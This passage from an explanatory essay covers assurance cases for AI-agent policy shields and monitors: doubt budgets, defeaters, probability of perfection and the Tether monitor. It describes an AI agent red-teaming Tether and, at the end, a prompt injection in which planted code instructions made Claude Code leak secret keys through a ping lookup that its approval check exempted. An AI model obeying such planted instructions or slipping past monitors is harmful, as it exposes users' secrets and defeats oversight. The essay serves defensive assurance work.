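With invented figures for the four claims about compliance with the written policy, the bound works out as follows.

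| Claim | Doubt without a proof | Doubt with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Facts | 2% | 2% |
| Translation | 5% | 5% |
| Enforcement | 3% | 0.01% |
| Sum | 10.5% | 7.51% |

The proof reduces the doubt about enforcement by a factor of 300, but it reduces the total doubt by only a little over a quarter. Two-thirds of the remaining doubt is about translation. A safety case that presented the proof as the whole argument would report a doubt of 0.01%, although the assessor's own figures give a total of 7.51%. Halving the doubt about translation would reduce the total by nearly as much as the proof did, while a better proof could reduce it by at most another 0.01 percentage points.

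The bound holds even if the claims are not independent, because the sum counts any chance of two claims failing together twice and so comes out too high. Only the alternative, multiplying the confidences together, assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues state that the sum, which they call the "sum of doubts", does too. Multiplying gives almost the same doubts here, 10.1% and 7.4%. The true doubt cannot be lower than the largest single doubt, so with the proof it lies between 5% and 7.51%.

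Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a safety case about cyber misuse, using a template that researchers at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute helped to write. That part is meant to show that the developer would take a model offline within seven days of a new type of attack appearing. All seven of its components must hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each. They expect such levels to be extremely hard to reach, and this was only a small part of the whole case. The four claims about the airline agent would each need 98.75% for the same overall confidence.

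In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both are very conservative and don't account for how the parts of an argument support each other. They still consider the product exact for a chain such as the seven-day fragment, where each step's confidence already assumes that the previous steps succeeded. For two different checks on the same claim, they multiply the doubts instead. If a review of the translation leaves 20% doubt and a solver comparison leaves 25%, the combined doubt is 5%.

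Multiplying doubts requires the checks to be independent. If both checks tend to miss the same misreadings, the second may add nothing, which would leave the doubt at 20% and raise the airline agent's total from 7.51% to 22.51%. The final sum doesn't require independence, but the translation figure that goes into it may depend heavily on it. An assessor who writes "5%" for translation should therefore say how many separate readings of the policy support that figure. The hand-written airline rules shared a misreading with the compiled ones, so they would count for less than a full second reading.

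### Why doubt is not a probability of harm

Yu and colleagues' airline rules still contained errors after all their automatic checks, so an honest estimate of the chance that a translation is inexact would often be far above 5%. The shield may still be usable, because many mistranslations do little damage, but the safety case should assess the possible outcomes separately. Suppose that a minor gap, such as letting some customers check an extra bag for free, would cost the airline 400 a year, and a serious one, such as allowing refunds to a stranger's card, would cost 60,000.

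| Specification | Exact | Minor gap | Serious gap | Doubt | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 318 |
| B | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 1,510 |
| C | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 30% | 180 |

Specifications A and B are equally likely to contain a gap, but B's expected loss is nearly five times as high. C is six times as likely as A to contain a gap but is still the better choice, because any gap in it would almost certainly be minor.

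A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps the two quantities apart. If *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ the risk if it is, and *R*₂ the risk if it is not, then:

overall risk = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

If an exact translation causes no loss, the expected loss for specification A is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 6,360 = 318. Reporting only the 5% chance of a mistranslation leaves out *R*₂, the loss when the translation is wrong, which depends on what the agent's tools can do.

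The frequency of violations also depends on how often conversations reach the gap. Suppose specification A's serious gap, if it exists, would affect one conversation in 10,000, and the airline has 100,000 conversations a year. The expected number of violations is then 0.5% × 10 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. But violations are unlikely to be spread out this way, because there is a 99.5% chance that the gap does not exist and a 0.5% chance that it causes about ten violations every year until somebody fixes it. An attacker who found the gap could cause far more.

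Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish uncertainty *in* the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a flight, from uncertainty *about* the world, such as whether the evidence for a claim is conclusive. Doubt about a translation is the second kind. It does not average out over many conversations, because the same rules apply to all of them.

### Keeping objections in the case

Assurance 2.0 relies mainly on argument instead of arithmetic. Its authors want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have considered every credible objection and are confident that none remains that would change the decision. They record each objection as a *defeater*, a statement attached to the part of the argument it challenges. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, all of which apply to the translation claim:

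- A *rebutting* defeater gives evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded baggage charge that the policy forbids and the rules permit.
- An *undermining* defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. For example, the reference rules used to check the translation contain the same misreading of the basic-economy clause.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. A clean sample of ordinary calls, for instance, says little about calls made under attack.

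Until the developers investigate a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. An open objection to the translation therefore leaves the conclusion about the airline agent unsupported, however good the enforcement proof is. If the objection is sound, the developers have to change the rules or the argument, or show that the problem is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt. They keep the record either way, so that the next reviewer who notices the basic-economy clause can see how the earlier objection was handled.

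Averaging confidence across the claims would hide such a problem. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby answer, pointed out that with many quantitative methods, one very weak claim among 20 barely changes the result. If confidence in the airline translation fell to 50%, the average over the four claims would still be about 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign numbers only after the argument has passed logical review, which a claim with 50% confidence should fail.

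Small accepted doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt minor if it is tolerable alone but might not be alongside many others like it. They suggest that ten such doubts might be acceptable where 100 would not. An operator who accepts minor gaps in a specification should therefore count them and set a limit.

Developers are badly placed to find objections to their own safety case because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers within the organisation, and then outsiders, review the case with the explicit aim of finding flaws. They cite an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. For a shield, challengers could try to produce a tool call that the written policy forbids but the specification permits.

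Barrett and colleagues also point out that Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk of each residual doubt, but nobody can assess a hazard that nobody has foreseen, such as a new kind of cyberattack. An undiscovered gap in a specification is easier to handle, because it can permit only what the agent's tools make possible. If the refund tool cannot pay out more than 500 per booking, a misreading of the refund clause cannot cost more than that per booking.

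### The probability that a shield is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed another way to combine a proof with doubt. They consider a system with two components that fails only if both do. One component is complex and has a measurable failure rate. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in operation. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, presents the probability of perfection as a way to connect verification, which aims at correctness, with safety assessment, which needs probabilities.

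A shielded agent has a similar structure, since a violation requires the agent to attempt a forbidden call and the shield to let it through. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a simple product then gives a conservative bound. For the agent, it is:

P(violation) ≤ P(agent attempts one) × P(shield is not perfect)

A perfect shield allows no violations. For an imperfect shield, the formula uses the worst case, in which the shield misses every forbidden call the agent attempts. If the agent would attempt a violation in 10% of conversations and there is a 7.51% chance that the shield is imperfect, the bound is 0.75% of conversations. An assessor who counted only the 0.01% doubt about enforcement would report a bound of 0.001%.

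The second figure is wrong because perfection also depends on what the system is judged against. In slides titled *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby notes that correctness is relative to specifications, "which themselves may be flawed". He therefore defines perfection as correctness with respect to the critical claims in the system's safety case. For the airline, the critical claim concerns the written policy, so a shield that enforces a mistranslation without error is not perfect. This definition answers the objection about specifications, but somebody still has to get the critical claims right.

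The bound also assumes that the agent's attempted violations do not depend on whether the shield is flawed. That assumption fails if one model both translates the policy and acts as the agent, since it may misread the same clause in both roles. It also fails under attack, and if an attacker can make the agent attempt a violation in every conversation, the bound rises from 0.75% to 7.51%.

A good operating record is more informative when assessors already have reason to believe that the system has no critical faults. If they know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without a failure is about even. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an assessor who starts out 95% confident that the system has no critical faults can expect roughly another 10*n* hours without a failure. They think this helps to explain why regulators can certify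 aircraft even though no test programme could demonstrate the required failure rates. The reasoning applies to a shield only if somebody would notice a failure, so a year without complaints is weak evidence that no refund went to the wrong card.

### What established standards require

Aviation and automotive standards treat validating requirements as a separate task. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that several of these concern requirements and specifications rather than code, including one that each low-level requirement be verifiable. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, adds an objective that the formalised requirements be correct. A team can therefore complete a proof and still fail this objective, which corresponds to the translation claim. An earlier stage of development, with its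 own guidance, addresses whether the requirements describe the right behaviour for the aircraft.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, comes closer to the policy claim. It covers harm from a car whose parts all work as designed, including harm caused by an insufficient specification, such as one that overlooks a type of road user. Developers have to look for unknown hazardous situations and keep looking after the car is on sale. Neither standard applies to customer-service agents, and Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

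Bloomfield and Rushby use an example to show why specification errors deserve separate attention. They suppose that a specification has a 1% chance of being wrong. A system built from a correct specification has a 99% chance of being correct, and one built from a wrong specification has a 50% chance. The test oracle, which decides whether each test has passed, is correct in 95% of cases if the specification is right but in only 2% if it is wrong. They stress that they made these numbers up.

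On these inputs, wrong specifications are rare but account for about a third of all incorrect systems. They also make testing much less effective, because the tests contain the same mistake. An incorrect system passes its tests about 6% of the time if the specification is right and about 30% if it is wrong. The expected verdicts in a shield's tests should therefore come from the written policy and never from the compiled rules.

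### Tether's assurance beyond its monitor

Of the systems described so far, Tether comes closest to providing separate evidence for each claim. Sistla and colleagues devote a section of their paper to assurance beyond the verified monitor, and the rest of the paper provides more evidence. The evidence is strongest for the monitor itself, since Lean checked the proofs about how it combines rules and updates its labels.

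The monitor does not check shell commands directly. A separate component infers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one" from each command's system calls. Sistla and colleagues call this mapping the semantic contract and state that Tether's guarantees hold only if it is right. Because they could not prove the mapping correct, they tested it. A program generated random chains of file operations with known correct verdicts, then carried out each step in a randomly chosen way, for instance by sending a file through three commands in a row instead of copying it. Any difference between the expected verdict and the monitor's revealed a fault in the inference.

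They also had an AI agent try to defeat the system in ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system as they fixed faults such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. The zero result comes from a single attacking model, which was limited to the kinds of action that Tether claims to cover.

Sistla and colleagues list what they trust without proof, including the operating-system kernel, the tracing layer and the network proxy. They also name channels that bypass ordinary system calls, such as shared memory, and block access to them. A reviewer checking mediation can use this list to decide where to look for an unguarded route.

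The benchmarks came with no written policy, so Sistla and colleagues started from high-level safety goals, and a language model drafted the rules. The result has 24 rules and many exceptions. They proved seven short statements about the rules instead of comparing the rules with a prose document. The statements hold from any starting state and for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never reaches a host outside the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checked them, so an error by the model could not make a false statement pass.

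The seven statements are easier to judge than the 24 rules, but they depend on labels and lists that people supply for each task. If nobody labels a customer file as sensitive, the agent can upload it without violating any of the seven. The risk of a wrong specification therefore lies mainly in the labels, exempt paths and approved hosts, so a safety case for Tether would need separate evidence about them.

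The researchers also refined the rules on recorded sessions from the benchmarks they used to measure performance, so the reported detection and false-alarm rates may be better than a new deployment would achieve. They report that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which no such safety case covers.

Tether stopped 74 harmless sessions. In 57 of them, the agent had edited a protected file that the task did not mention or contacted an undeclared host, and Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to stop these. Whether they count as errors depends on what the operator wants, which only a written policy could settle. The other 17 were mistakes by the inference component, which inferred that the agent had read secret files when a search command had merely opened them.

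### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many safety engineers distrust figures such as 7.51%. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). By Barrett and colleagues' count, one viewed quantitative methods positively and 13 viewed them negatively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the qualitative evidence for a claim to a single number. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods by altering their authors' examples and got implausible results from all of them.

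Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their newer method avoids those results, but it also produces odd ones. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90%, for a combined confidence of 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two checks are independent enough, the formula returns 89.5%, less than testing provides alone. This is because the formula assigns no confidence to the case in which the checks overlap, although the testing would still support the claim.

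A consistent number can also look more reliable than it is. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections were to succeed. Over ten runs, the estimate for the objection that developers would have an incentive not to shut a model down was 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that 67% is right, since models with the same blind spot would agree every time.

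Describing risk in words instead of numbers can cause misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns that the calculations left out. Diemert and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to report how many of the identified objections the developers have resolved, for example 9 out of 12. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but it gives an objection about baggage fees the same weight as one about refunds to strangers, and developers could improve the score by adding trivial objections and resolving them.

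The objection is decisive against publishing 92.49% as the probability that an airline agent is safe, but weaker against using the figures to compare options. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using them to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. In the union-bound example, if the doubt about translation ranged from 2% to 20%, the total doubt would range from 4.51% to 22.51%. Across that range, improving the proof would reduce the total by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the advice to work on the translation does not depend on the invented 5%. A safety case should give such ranges, explain where they come from, and test whether the decision changes within them.

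### What the case should state, and when it lapses

The conclusion of the airline's safety case should identify a specification and the policy it came from. For example, it could be that if the facts are accurate and every tool call passes through the shield, no call breaks version 14 of the rules, which the airline compiled from its policy of 3 November. A separate claim should cover how well version 14 matches that policy, with the supporting evidence.

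The safety case should also list every clause that the rules do not encode, with the safeguard, if any, that covers it. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 42 of the airline policy's 51 requirements, so the list for that policy would have at least nine entries. A human reviewer or a second model might cover some of these clauses, while others might have no safeguard. A decision-maker can accept an uncovered clause about tone more easily than one about compensation, but needs the list to see which clauses are uncovered.

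A safety case should estimate how often the shield stops harmless sessions as well as how often it misses attacks. Tether raised false alarms in 4.7% of harmless sessions overall. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, it would stop about 47 harmless sessions for every attack.

For the clauses where a violation would do the most damage, the operator should add a safeguard that does not depend on the specification. One example is a payment limit inside the refund software, preferably set by someone who worked from the written policy and had not seen the compiled rules. If such a limit cut the annual loss from specification A's serious gap from 60,000 to 6,000, the expected loss would fall from 318 to 48, although the doubt about the translation would still be 5%.

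Finally, the case should say which changes make its claims unsupported until somebody reviews them.

| Change | Claims to review |
|---|---|
| The airline edits its written policy | Policy, translation |
| Somebody edits the rules or predicates | Translation, facts |
| A tool gains a function or an argument | Translation, facts, mediation |
| The agent gets a new tool or network connection | Policy, translation, mediation |
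| A different model judges a predicate | Facts |
| A different model acts as the agent | None of the five directly, but the rate of attempted violations may change |
| A violation or a wrongful refusal comes to light | Whichever claim it contradicts |

Enforcement does not appear in the table because a proof like FORGE's holds for any set of rules. This is convenient for engineers but could mislead readers of the case. After a careless edit to the refund rules, the operator could still truthfully call the shield formally verified, even though the evidence for the translation would no longer apply.

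Reviewers also need to know everything a tool does, including its side effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. It exempted `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name on the internet. Instructions planted in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into that name, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker.
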